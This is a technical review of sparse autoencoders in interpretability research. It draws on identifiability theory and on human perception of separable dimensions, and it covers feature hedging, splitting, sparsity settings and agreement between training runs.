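Most SAEs allow only positive latent values, and their dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite decoder directions (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*). A quantity with two opposite ends may therefore take two latents. If a model represented temperature along a single line, an SAE might have one latent for "hot" and another for "cold". Anyone who counted latents would then find two units where the model has one.

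A colour word also covers more than one dimension. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) describes a theory by the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors in which natural concepts are convex regions of a psychological space. Red would then be a region of colour space limited in hue, saturation and brightness, since a pale enough red is pink. A latent that matched the word "red" perfectly would therefore combine three dimensions that people find hard to separate.

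For a set of latents to work as a dimension, the pattern of activity across the set has to identify the value on that dimension. For colour, every coloured object should activate at least one latent in the set, and different colours should produce different patterns. Similar colours should produce similar patterns, so that the order of the colours can be recovered. The pattern for a given colour should also stay the same when the shape changes, a requirement that resembles perceptual separability in general recognition theory. Researchers must also find the set, because an SAE's list of latents doesn't label "red" and "blue" as alternatives on one dimension and "square" as a value on another.

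*Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) showed how separate features can encode a dimension. It represents each object as a set of features, usually properties that an object either has or lacks. Tones that differ only in loudness could have nested sets, such as {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, with each louder tone keeping the features of the quieter ones. Tones that differ only in pitch could have a chain of overlapping sets, such as {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}, where neighbouring tones share two features and the lowest and highest share one. A single latent can replace the nested sets, because its value can rise with loudness. A group of colour latents would have to encode colours with something more like the chain of overlapping sets.

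Tversky's contrast model computes the similarity of object a to object b from their feature sets, A and B:

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

The three terms cover the features that the objects share, those that only a has and those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a group of features is, and the weights θ, α and β can change with the task. If α and β are unequal, the similarity of a to b can differ from the similarity of b to a. People in Tversky's studies judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea, which no measure of distance can reproduce.

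The model also connects latents to the similarity ratings that psychologists use to test separability. Suppose similarity depends only on differences, and all features count equally. If colours and shapes have their own latents, a red square and a red circle differ in two features ("square" and "circle"), while a red square and a blue circle differ in four. The differences in colour and shape add up, as in the city-block metric that fits separable dimensions. If each coloured shape has its own latent, both pairs differ in two features, so a red square is as similar to a blue circle as to a red one. People's ratings of coloured shapes could therefore be evidence for one set of latents over the other, even if both reconstructed the activations equally well.

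Some labels don't belong to a dimension. Tversky thought it was better to describe faces, countries and personalities with many qualitative features than with a few quantitative dimensions. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is similar, since it is not obviously a value on any dimension that people could attend to or ignore.

Some experiments on people test individual values, which makes them easier to compare with latents. Treisman and Gelade asked six people to find a green T among brown Ts and green Xs. Search time rose steadily with the number of letters, which implied that each letter took about 60 milliseconds to check. When the target was either a blue letter or an S, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds on displays that contained a target. Treisman and Gelade inferred that people register colours and shapes across the whole display at once, but need attention to combine them.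 If colour and shape were integral, a green T should have been as easy to find as a single feature. A "green T" latent would resemble a detector that these six people appeared to lack, though Treisman and Gelade suggested that long practice might create one.

### From labelled latents to human dimensions

The argument for treating latents as human dimensions has three steps, each of which needs different evidence: the latents are sparse and easy to label, they are therefore the model's own units, and these units therefore match the dimensions that people separate.

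Sparsity needs little testing because training enforces it. Ease of labelling needs tests in two directions. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one latent is active on every tiger in a set of images but also on every car. A researcher who starts with the concept "tiger" and looks for latents that cover it will find this one, while a researcher who starts with the latent ought to label it "tiger or car". Testing the label "tiger" therefore means looking both for tigers on which the latent is inactive and for other things on which it is active.

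Researchers need evidence that well-labelled latents do not depend on chance differences in training before concluding that they are the model's own units. Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between training runs as a minimum requirement. If two SAEs trained on the same activations produce different results, at least one of them has not found the model's units. The SAEs must match in both their decoder directions and the latents that are active on each input, because two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still represent the same activation with different latents.

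A small case shows how. Let three latents have decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and let the activation be (1.6, 0.8). Then

(1.6, 0.8) = 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8)

(1.6, 0.8) = 1.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1)

Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, so a TopK SAE with k set to 2 could learn either. An L1 penalty would favour the description with values 1 and 1, because its values add up to 2 and the other's add up to 2.4. That preference comes from the penalty and is not evidence of which latents the model itself uses.

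A latent that appears in every training run may still be a product of the SAE's objective. If a combined "red square" latent lowers the sparsity penalty, every run may produce one. Comparing different types of SAE helps, since Hindupur and colleagues found that changing the architecture can reveal some concepts and hide others. Interventions provide more direct evidence. If a latent is one of the model's units, changing it should alter the model's behaviour as expected from its label, and by more than a similar change to an arbitrary direction would.

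Testing whether a model's features match the dimensions people treat as separate requires human data on the same stimuli, which should include integral dimensions such as hue and brightness. A model that kept every pair of dimensions apart would match people on colour and shape but differ from them on hue and brightness. Garner's measure relies on response times, so it has no direct counterpart in a network that performs the same number of steps on every image. Researchers can instead test whether the model's representation of hue shifts when brightness changes, which is closer to a test of perceptual separability than of Garner interference.

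A model's real units may not match any human dimension. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument that machines have concepts people have no words for. Latents could also match human dimensions without being the model's units, because photographs and text reflect human categories, and the people or language models that label latents describe them in human words. Agreement with human judgements is therefore weak evidence about how the model works unless interventions support the same conclusion.

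### Why the data alone do not determine the factors

An SAE learns from activations without a list of the factors behind them. Statisticians faced the same difficulty decades earlier when they tried to recover hidden factors from measurements that mixed them.

Suppose a collection of grey squares varies in size and lightness, two dimensions that people tend to sort by one at a time. Let s₁ be a square's size and s₂ its lightness, each measured in standard deviations from the average. If both follow a normal, or Gaussian, distribution and are independent, their joint density is

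p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

Now mix the two into new variables:

t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2  and  t₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

t₁ is high for large, light squares and t₂ for large, dark ones. Since t₁² + t₂² equals s₁² + s₂², the new variables have the same density as the old ones and are also independent. A plot of the squares is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. An algorithm given only this cloud has no basis for choosing size and lightness over the two mixtures. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) shows that the same holds for any number of Gaussian factors. More data would not help, because both descriptions predict the same data.

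The ambiguity largely disappears if the factors are not Gaussian and the data are a linear mixture of them. If size and lightness were spread evenly between fixed limits, the plot would be a square. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which a very high value of one variable forces the other to be near the middle, so the rotated variables are no longer independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference to recover the factors, except for their order and scale. A sum of independent variables is generally closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA looks for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. Darmois and Skitovich proved the underlying result in the 1950s, and Comon set out its use for ICA in 1994.

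Sparse factors, which are zero on most inputs and occasionally large, are far from Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, as nearly the same model as ICA, but with noise and more components than measurements. Sparsity can therefore break the rotational symmetry that prevents Gaussian factors from being separated, but having more components than measurements means that recovery is guaranteed only under further conditions.

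If the mixture may be non-linear, independence is not enough to identify the factors behind the data, as a construction Darmois gave in 1952 shows. Children's ages and heights, for example, are strongly related, but replacing each child's height with its rank among children of the same age gives a variable that is independent of age. Age and rank could then be mistaken for the two independent factors. Starting with some mixture of age and height, instead of age, gives another pair of independent "factors".

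Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version of this result for machine learning. Any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density can be transformed in infinitely many ways into new factors that have the same distribution but each depend on every old factor. With two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, one such transformation converts each to a Gaussian variable, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and maps the results back to the range 0 to 1. The point (0.50, 0.84) becomes roughly (0, 1), then (−0.71, 0.71), and finally (0.24, 0.76).

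Suppose a method finds a representation with one unit for each original factor. In a second explanation of the same data, the transformed factors are the real ones, and the representation is completely entangled relative to them. The method cannot distinguish the two explanations, because they predict identical observations. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others, that suit the structure of the data.

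They also trained more than 12,000 networks with six methods on seven image datasets whose factors were known. Random starting points and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good networks without using the known factors. These networks were variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a short list of numbers, so the results do not carry over directly to SAEs. The theorem also leaves open whether real data have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit.

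Further assumptions can make the factors recoverable. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) shows that factors mixed non-linearly can be recovered if small changes in different factors always move the data in perpendicular directions and at most one factor is Gaussian. For SAEs, the corresponding assumptions are that activations are sums of directions and that few latents are needed at once. Hindupur and colleagues apply the lesson from Locatello's theorem to SAEs, saying that an SAE finds a concept only if the concept's arrangement in the model fits the SAE's assumptions.

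Additional observations can replace some assumptions. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that researchers can recover non-linear factors when they also know how the data change over time, or have a suitable second variable that affects the factors. Human judgements could provide such information about the grey squares. If people's dissimilarity ratings follow the city-block metric, they will fit size and lightness better than the two mixtures, even though the squares have the same distribution in both descriptions.

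## When a sparse dictionary recovers the factors behind the data

If grey squares form a round cloud when plotted by size and lightness, the shape of the cloud doesn't distinguish those two axes from two mixtures of them. An SAE also has a sparsity penalty, which depends on the axes its latents lie along. Whether the axes with the lowest penalty are the true factors depends on how often the factors occur and in what combinations.

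### How an L1 penalty selects axes

Suppose a model stores redness and squareness along perpendicular directions, and an input has redness of strength 1 and no squareness. On the true axes, its coordinates are (1, 0), and the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the coordinates' sizes, is 1. On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same input has two coordinates of size 0.71, and the penalty rises to about 1.41. Both sets of axes reconstruct the input exactly. A penalty on the squares of the coordinates would be 1 in both cases, so it would not favor either set.

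When both factors are present at strength 1, however, the penalty is 2 on the true axes and only 1.41 on the turned ones, because the input lies along one of the turned axes. The true axes therefore have the lower average penalty only if such inputs are uncommon. If each factor is present independently with probability p, the average penalty is 2p on the true axes and √2 × p(2 − p) on the turned ones. At p = 0.1, the averages are 0.20 on the true axes and 0.27 on the turned ones. The turned axes have the lower average when p is above about 0.59.

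Some factors are always present, such as the size and lightness of a grey square. If both are spread evenly between −1 and 1 around their averages, the mean L1 penalty is 1 on the true axes and about 0.94 on axes turned 45 degrees, so latents for "large and light" or "large and dark" would have a lower penalty than latents for size and lightness. If both are Gaussian, the penalty is the same in every orientation. Independent component analysis can recover evenly spread factors because it uses any departure from a Gaussian. The L1 penalty is lowest on the true axes only for factors that are mostly near zero and occasionally large.

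The L1 penalty on a list of latent values is the city-block distance between that list and zero, so it changes when the axes are rotated. Psychologists use the city-block metric only for pairs of dimensions where it fits people's ratings, but a researcher training an SAE chooses the L1 penalty beforehand and applies it to every activation. An SAE can therefore have definite axes for dimensions that people perceive as a whole.

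SAE latents can differ from the dimensions people treat as separate. People sort Garner's four coloured shapes by colour without interference from shape, but an SAE with four latents has a lower sparsity penalty if it uses one for each coloured shape than if it uses separate latents for colours and shapes. Anders and colleagues' small SAEs mostly learned such combinations.

### A condition on optimal latents

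In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell studies an idealised SAE that always finds the best latent values for each input. After training, no small change to the latents should reduce the loss. This condition restricts which latents can coexist.

Let mⱼ be the average value of latent j over all inputs, and let cos θⱼₖ be the cosine between the decoder directions of latents j and k. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For a pair of latents, the condition is

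min(zⱼ/mⱼ) ≤ 1 − cos θⱼₖ ≤ max(zⱼ/mⱼ), taken over the inputs on which zₖ = 0

While latent k is off, latent j must vary enough for its range to include a value that depends on the angle θⱼₖ between the two decoder directions. The full condition applies to all latents jointly and requires the list of values 1 − cos θⱼₖ, one for each j, to be a weighted average of the lists of zⱼ/mⱼ observed while latent k is off.

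Suppose a "red" latent is 1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.1. If its direction is perpendicular to that of a "square" latent, the middle term, 1 − cos θ, is 1. Some inputs without squares are red and others aren't, so zⱼ/mⱼ ranges from 0 to 10 on those inputs and the pair passes. It would pass at any other angle too, because 1 − cos θ is always between 0 and 2.

The condition comes from what happens when a little squareness is blended into the "red" latent. Adding squareness makes the latent active on blue squares, where it previously added nothing to the penalty. Subtracting squareness would make it negative on blue squares, but SAE latents can't be negative, so its value has to rise on other inputs to compensate. Blending in either direction therefore increases the penalty. If there were no blue squares, blending would no longer increase the penalty in this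 way.

Dorrell derives a simpler sufficient condition called range independence, which holds when switching one factor off leaves the full range of the others unchanged. It is weaker than statistical independence because it depends on which values occur, not how often. Two factors can be strongly correlated and still meet the condition if each sometimes reaches its extremes without the other. The condition fails when one factor occurs only if another is present, which leads to feature absorption.

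Independent sparse factors pass because each takes its full range of values while the others are absent. Mutually exclusive categories, such as the possible colours of a patch, can pass too. Suppose colour j occurs on a share qⱼ of inputs and some inputs have no colour. Giving each colour its own latent meets the condition exactly when, for every colour k,

Σ qⱼ(1 − cos θⱼₖ) ≤ 1, summed over all the other colours j

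If the decoder directions are perpendicular, the sum is the combined share of the other colours, which is always below 1. If the other directions are all opposite to colour k's, the sum is twice that share. For every arrangement of the directions to pass, the other colours must therefore together cover at most half of the inputs. With five equally common colours, this means at least 37.5% of inputs must have no colour.

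If every input has a colour, the sum must equal 1, which is impossible with perpendicular directions. Five equally common colours can still have one latent each if each latent's direction points from the average of the five towards its own colour. The cosine between any two directions is then −1/4, and the sum is 4 × 0.2 × (1 + 1/4) = 1.

Passing the condition shows that latents are compatible with the objective, but not that they are the true factors. "Red square", "blue square" and "red circle" are also mutually exclusive categories, so latents for them can pass. Separate latents for evenly spread size and lightness also pass, even though rotating the axes would lower the penalty, because the condition covers only the first-order effect of a change. Range independence protects an existing latent but does not guarantee that every factor gets one. Dorrell shows that an SAE can stably leave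 a missing factor in the reconstruction error if that factor varies widely enough while each existing latent is off.

### The condition in trained SAEs

Dorrell first trained dictionaries with two latents on synthetic data, varying the angle between the factors' directions. The latents mixed the factors only where the condition predicted they would.

Dorrell next tested an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. He checked every ordered pair among the roughly 3,700 latents active on more than 0.5% of tokens in text from OpenWebText, the training dataset. None of the 14 million pairs violated the condition. Including rarer latents raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and still none violated it.

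Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers and found 146 violations at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, and none at layers 7 and 9. Layer 10 had only three violations, although the SAE's reconstruction error there was larger than the variance of the activations. So a low count does not show that an SAE suits the data.

Changing the text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One latent responded to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia, it was active so often that it was active every time a second latent was. The second latent responded to words such as "as" and "like", and on English text it had nearly always been active without the first. A label based on English examples would not reflect this change.

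A pair of latents can easily pass the test on the training data, because one token on which latent j is strongly active and latent k is off can be enough. Dorrell also tested larger groups of latents, but not exhaustively. The results support the theory's prediction of how the objective shapes trained SAEs, but they do not establish that the latents are the factors behind the text, because an SAE with many latents that combine factors could give the same result.

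Testing recovery requires data whose factors are known. In *A is for Absorption*, an SAE exactly recovered four independent factors that lay along perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. One factor was present in 25% of inputs, and each of the others in 5%. These factors are sparse and range-independent, so the result agrees with the theory. The conditions also made recovery especially easy, because there was no superposition and the SAE had exactly one latent for each factor.

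Recovery is less certain when there are more factors than dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues that used 3,200 factors in 100 dimensions, with no correlations or hierarchy among the factors. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, enough for one per factor. When all factors were equally common, two popular types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but had a latent close to the true direction for only three factors. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the factors in the same setting. Factors can therefore be hard to recover even when they are unrelated, and a reconstruction score may not reveal the failure.

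### Too few latents

Correlated factors cause further problems when an SAE has fewer latents than factors. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two factors. One factor appeared on 25% of inputs. When the other appeared independently on 20%, the latent matched the more common factor exactly.

The researchers then made the second factor present on 20% of inputs that contained the first and on 10% of those that did not. The latent now included some of the second factor. When they swapped the percentages, the latent included a negative amount of the second factor. They called this mixing feature hedging.

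A simplified calculation shows why hedging reduces reconstruction error. Call the factors "red" and "square", and suppose the only latent is active exactly when an input is red. If 20% of red things and 10% of other things are square, the best estimate of squareness is 0.2 when the latent is active and 0.1 when it is not. The constant vector c can supply 0.1 for every input, and the latent's decoder direction adds another 0.1 when the latent is active. If the percentages are swapped, c supplies 0.2 and the latent subtracts 0.1. If the factors are independent, the two estimates are equal, so c supplies all of the squareness.

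A stronger L1 penalty removed hedging between the positively correlated factors, because a latent that includes some squareness also activates on squares that aren't red, which the penalty discourages. It did not help when the factors were negatively correlated, because the mixing then causes no extra activity. With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both factors in both cases, so correlation alone did not prevent recovery.

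Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than their models have concepts. Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing training. If an old latent had been covering part of a missing concept, its decoder direction should shift once the concept gets its own latent. They measured how far the old latents shifted along the new latents' directions and subtracted the shift along random directions. The difference was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, and it fell as width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero.

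Random directions are a lenient baseline, because trained latents point where activations vary most and old latents may move toward those directions for other reasons. The trend with width is more convincing than the exact values. One case also fits the explanation well. When the researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, the new latent responded to style sheets linked from web pages. The old latent that lost the most in that direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

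### Too few or too many active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix factors if it allows too few latents to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data with five factors, each present on 40% of inputs, so the average input had two. One factor was positively correlated with the other four. They used BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per input across a batch.

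With L0 set to 2, the SAE recovered all five factors. With L0 set to 1.8, the latents for four of the factors each included some of the fifth, which was correlated with them. The researchers had started this SAE at the correct solution, so training moved it away. When they made the correlations negative, the latents included a negative amount of the fifth factor instead.

They repeated the experiment with 50 correlated factors, 11 of them present on average:

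| L0 | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed several factors |
| 11 | Every latent matched one factor |
| 18 | Many latents matched one factor, others mixed several |

With L0 at 5, the mixed SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built by hand from the true factors had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error. Researchers often compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0, which would favour the wrong SAE here.

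The mixing caused by starting with too low an L0 is hard to undo by raising L0 later in training. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training recovered the factors, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many mixed latents.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown. In the synthetic data, the decoder directions overlapped least when L0 was correct, because mixed latents tend to share components. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured this overlap in SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and found that it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes that could use only a few latents also did best at an L0 near 200. Many openly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they concluded that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse.

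That conclusion is less secure than the synthetic results. In one set of Gemma SAEs, the overlap stayed nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so researchers could use it to rule out very low values but not to identify the best one. *A is for Absorption* points to lower values for one kind of concept, a word's first letter. In Gemma-2-2B, single latents for first letters were most accurate with L0 between 25 and 50 in the earlier layers and between 50 and 100 in the later ones. A single L0 may not suit all latents, since at an L0 of 750 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents were active too often and others too rarely.

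### What the encoder can compute

In Dorrell's theory, each input gets the best possible latent values, but a real SAE's encoder has to calculate them in one step, usually with a weighted sum and a threshold for each latent. Dorrell notes that an ordinary ReLU SAE can reach the ideal solution if its decoder directions are perpendicular or, more generally, if no two of them have a positive cosine. A space can hold at most twice as many such directions as it has dimensions. GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activations would therefore allow at most 1,536 latents, far fewer than the 24,576 in the SAE that Dorrell tested.

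The type of encoder affects which factors an SAE can recover. Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters of points in two dimensions, treating each cluster as a concept and scoring latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on every point in a concept's cluster and no others. A straight line could separate the outer clusters from the rest, but not those nearer the centre. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but no more than 0.5 on one that it could not. More training data would not fix this, because each latent in these SAEs can only divide the points along a straight line.

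In another experiment by Hindupur and colleagues, TopK SAEs had difficulty when concepts differed in complexity. The data had five clusters, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAEs used the same number of latents for all five, and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster. For images, a fixed k would use as many latents for a plain wall as for a crowded street.

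The researchers also designed an SAE that compares each input with learned example points, so that its latents can respond to compact regions. It reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster in the two-dimensional test. Its design has its own assumption, that concepts differ by the distance between them, and it sometimes split one concept across several latents.

### Which separable pairs an SAE should recover

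These results allow predictions for pairs of dimensions that people separate. They assume that the model itself represents the two factors along different directions.

| Pair | How the factors occur | Expected latents |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape, many values of each | Every combination occurs, and each value is uncommon | One for each colour and one for each shape, if there are too few latents for every pair |
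| Colour and shape, two values of each | Every input has one of each | One for each coloured shape |
| Colour and shape of road signs | Octagons are always red | No independent pair of "red" and "octagon" latents |
| Size and lightness | Always present and evenly spread | Mixtures such as "large and light" |
| Size and lightness | Usually near average, occasionally extreme | Separate latents for the extremes of each |

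The last row follows partly from a one-dimensional case that Dorrell solved exactly. When the penalty is small, a factor needs one latent if it stays at its lowest value on more than half of inputs. Otherwise it needs two latents with opposite directions, such as one for "larger than usual" and one for "smaller than usual".

The predictions also depend on the SAE's width. Dorrell shows that even factors that combine freely can lose their separate latents when the dictionary is very wide.

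In every row of the table, people can attend to one dimension and ignore the other, yet the expected latents differ between rows. The same statistics should determine which latents an SAE learns for integral pairs. If a model stored saturation and brightness along perpendicular directions, and each was occasionally extreme without the other, an SAE should give them separate latents, even though people have trouble judging one while the other varies.

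## Feature splitting

The width researchers choose for an SAE affects how general its latents are. When they train a wider or sparser SAE on the same activations, several narrow latents often replace a single broad one. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Bricken and colleagues found a clear case of feature splitting in a one-layer language model. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, which represents computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. This latent seemed to be active on every token of base64 strings. In the SAE with 4,096 latents, three latents covered the same tokens. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third was active on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers saw no obvious pattern in it until they noticed its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces.

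The narrow latents carried information that the broad one lacked, because the division between letters and digits matches a difference in what the model predicts. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so a single-digit token never has another digit after it. The digit latent therefore raised the probability of a digit coming next much less than the letter latent did.

*A is for Absorption* describes another case in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, two latents matched the concept "starts with L", one active on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and the other on those starting with a capital "L". According to the paper, such a split is not a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to find and some tasks need the distinction.

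Bricken and colleagues measured splitting by comparing a wide SAE with a narrow one, whereas the researchers in the "L" case compared one SAE with a concept they chose. If the latter had chosen "starts with a capital L" instead, they would have found one latent and no split.

### Counting splits with a probe

*A is for Absorption* measures splitting with a k-sparse probe, a classifier that may use only k latents. The researchers first train a probe on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and rank the latents by weight. They then train new probes on the top latent alone, on the top two, and so on up to 15. Each probe's score is its F1, which combines precision P (the share of its positive answers that are right) with recall R (the share of true cases it finds):

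F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The method counts an additional latent as part of a split if it raises the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. Adding a second latent raised F1 sharply for "L" but barely changed it for "N". The researchers chose 0.03 after inspecting cases like these and seeing that splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

Suppose the lower-case latent covers 60% of the tokens that start with L, the capital latent covers the rest, and neither makes false detections. One latent then gives an F1 of 0.75 and both together give 1, so the method easily detects the split. But if the latents already in the probe cover 90% of the cases and the next one adds 5%, F1 rises only from 0.947 to 0.974. That is below the threshold, so a concept could lose many small pieces to narrow latents without the count showing it. (Some tokens activate none of the split latents, a failure called feature absorption.)

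Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, splits were more common when fewer latents were active. Width is therefore not the only setting that matters.

### Very wide dictionaries

Dorrell's condition on optimal latents explains why a sparsity penalty discourages general latents. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "dog" and one for "labrador". Whenever the "dog" latent is off, the "labrador" latent is off too. The condition then requires 1 − cos θ to be zero, which means the two decoder directions must be identical. An optimal SAE therefore cannot have both as distinct latents. It can have a latent for each breed instead, since breeds are mutually exclusive.

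Dorrell also asks whether splitting ever stops as a dictionary grows. If an SAE rebuilds an activation from two latents, a spare latent whose decoder direction points straight at that activation can rebuild it equally well with a smaller penalty, just as a "red square" latent can replace "red" and "square". Doing this for every activation leads to a dictionary with one latent per activation, which Dorrell shows is a global optimum.

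One latent can represent all the activations on the same ray, a straight line running outwards from the constant vector c, because they differ only in strength. Activations within a distance λ of c need no latent. The number of rays needed to reach the remaining activations determines how many latents the optimum requires. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four ever became active, one for each arm.

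Dorrell's result does not support researchers' hope that a wide enough SAE would contain the model's true features and change little if widened further, unless the activations lie on a few rays. That is unlikely for text, because each new context shifts the activation slightly. An extra latent can reduce the loss as long as the SAE misses some activation by more than λ. A falling loss is therefore not evidence that the new latents are concepts, since latents for individual examples would reduce it too.

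Real SAEs are far from this limit because they have far fewer latents than training activations. The argument also depends on the L1 penalty. In a TopK SAE, using two latents instead of one adds nothing to the loss as long as the total number of active latents stays within k, so the pressure to merge them is weaker.

### Comparing SAEs of different widths

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that cannot be broken down further. They used eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two from Gemma Scope.

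To compare SAEs of two widths, they matched each latent in the wider SAE to the most similar decoder direction in the narrower one. In the GPT-2 SAEs, they classed a latent as new if this cosine similarity was below 0.7. They chose the threshold by adding latents to the narrower SAE one at a time and measuring the change in reconstruction error. Latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the error and more similar ones to increase it, because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

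The second-narrowest SAE has 1,536 latents, and 657 of them (about 43%) were new relative to the SAE with 768. Adding all the new latents to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the narrower SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. The narrower SAE's error averaged 3.29 where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere, compared with 2.52 and 2.23 for the wider SAE. The narrower SAE had missed information about the phrase, so the new latent had not split from a broader one. The share of latents counted as new depends on the similarity threshold, which was 0.4 for the Gemma SAEs.

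The other 879 latents resembled at least one in the narrower SAE. Some were specialised versions of a single broad latent, as in the base64 case. Others resembled several latents, which suggests that the wider SAE had combined concepts the narrower one represented separately.

Leask and colleagues then looked for parts within latents by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active on each direction. It split the direction for "Albert Einstein" into parts labelled as scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split the direction for "rugby" into parts labelled as sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.

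The researchers tested the parts by giving a language model descriptions of them and asking which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The other four options were random latents, so the parts only had to indicate the general topic. The parts also resembled latents from an ordinary SAE of similar width, which supports the view that wide SAEs combine what narrow SAEs represent separately.

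The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Its sparsity constraint also pushes it to describe any vector with few parts. A model might have a separate direction for Einstein that lies close to its direction for scientists because the two concepts are related. The meta-SAE would then list "scientist" as a part even if the model never built one concept from the other. Leask and colleagues show more convincingly that a latent can be divided than that the model divides it the same way.

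### Agreement between training runs

If SAEs of the same width and sparsity also learn different latents, choosing a width does not determine which latents a researcher will get. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder and once the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

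Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each run had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents still had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1.

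Agreement fell as SAEs became wider, rose with longer training, and was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs. This helps explain why earlier studies of narrower ReLU SAEs found over 90% agreement. For example, Leask and colleagues matched 94% of latents between GPT-2 SAEs of equal width.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in nearly all runs or in almost none. This average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures but not directly comparable with them, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model and width.

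The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and the unstable latents' labels more often described fragments of words. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. As a group, however, the unstable latents' directions covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. The runs therefore seem to produce different axes within a shared region, as different algorithms might for the round cloud of grey squares.

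Some disagreement may come from too little training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million activations. Under a matching rule like Paulo and Belrose's, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activations shared 2% of its latents with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%. For ReLU SAEs, the shares were 28% and 47%. Reconstruction at 50 million activations was already close to the reference's, so it was a poor indicator that most latents still differed.

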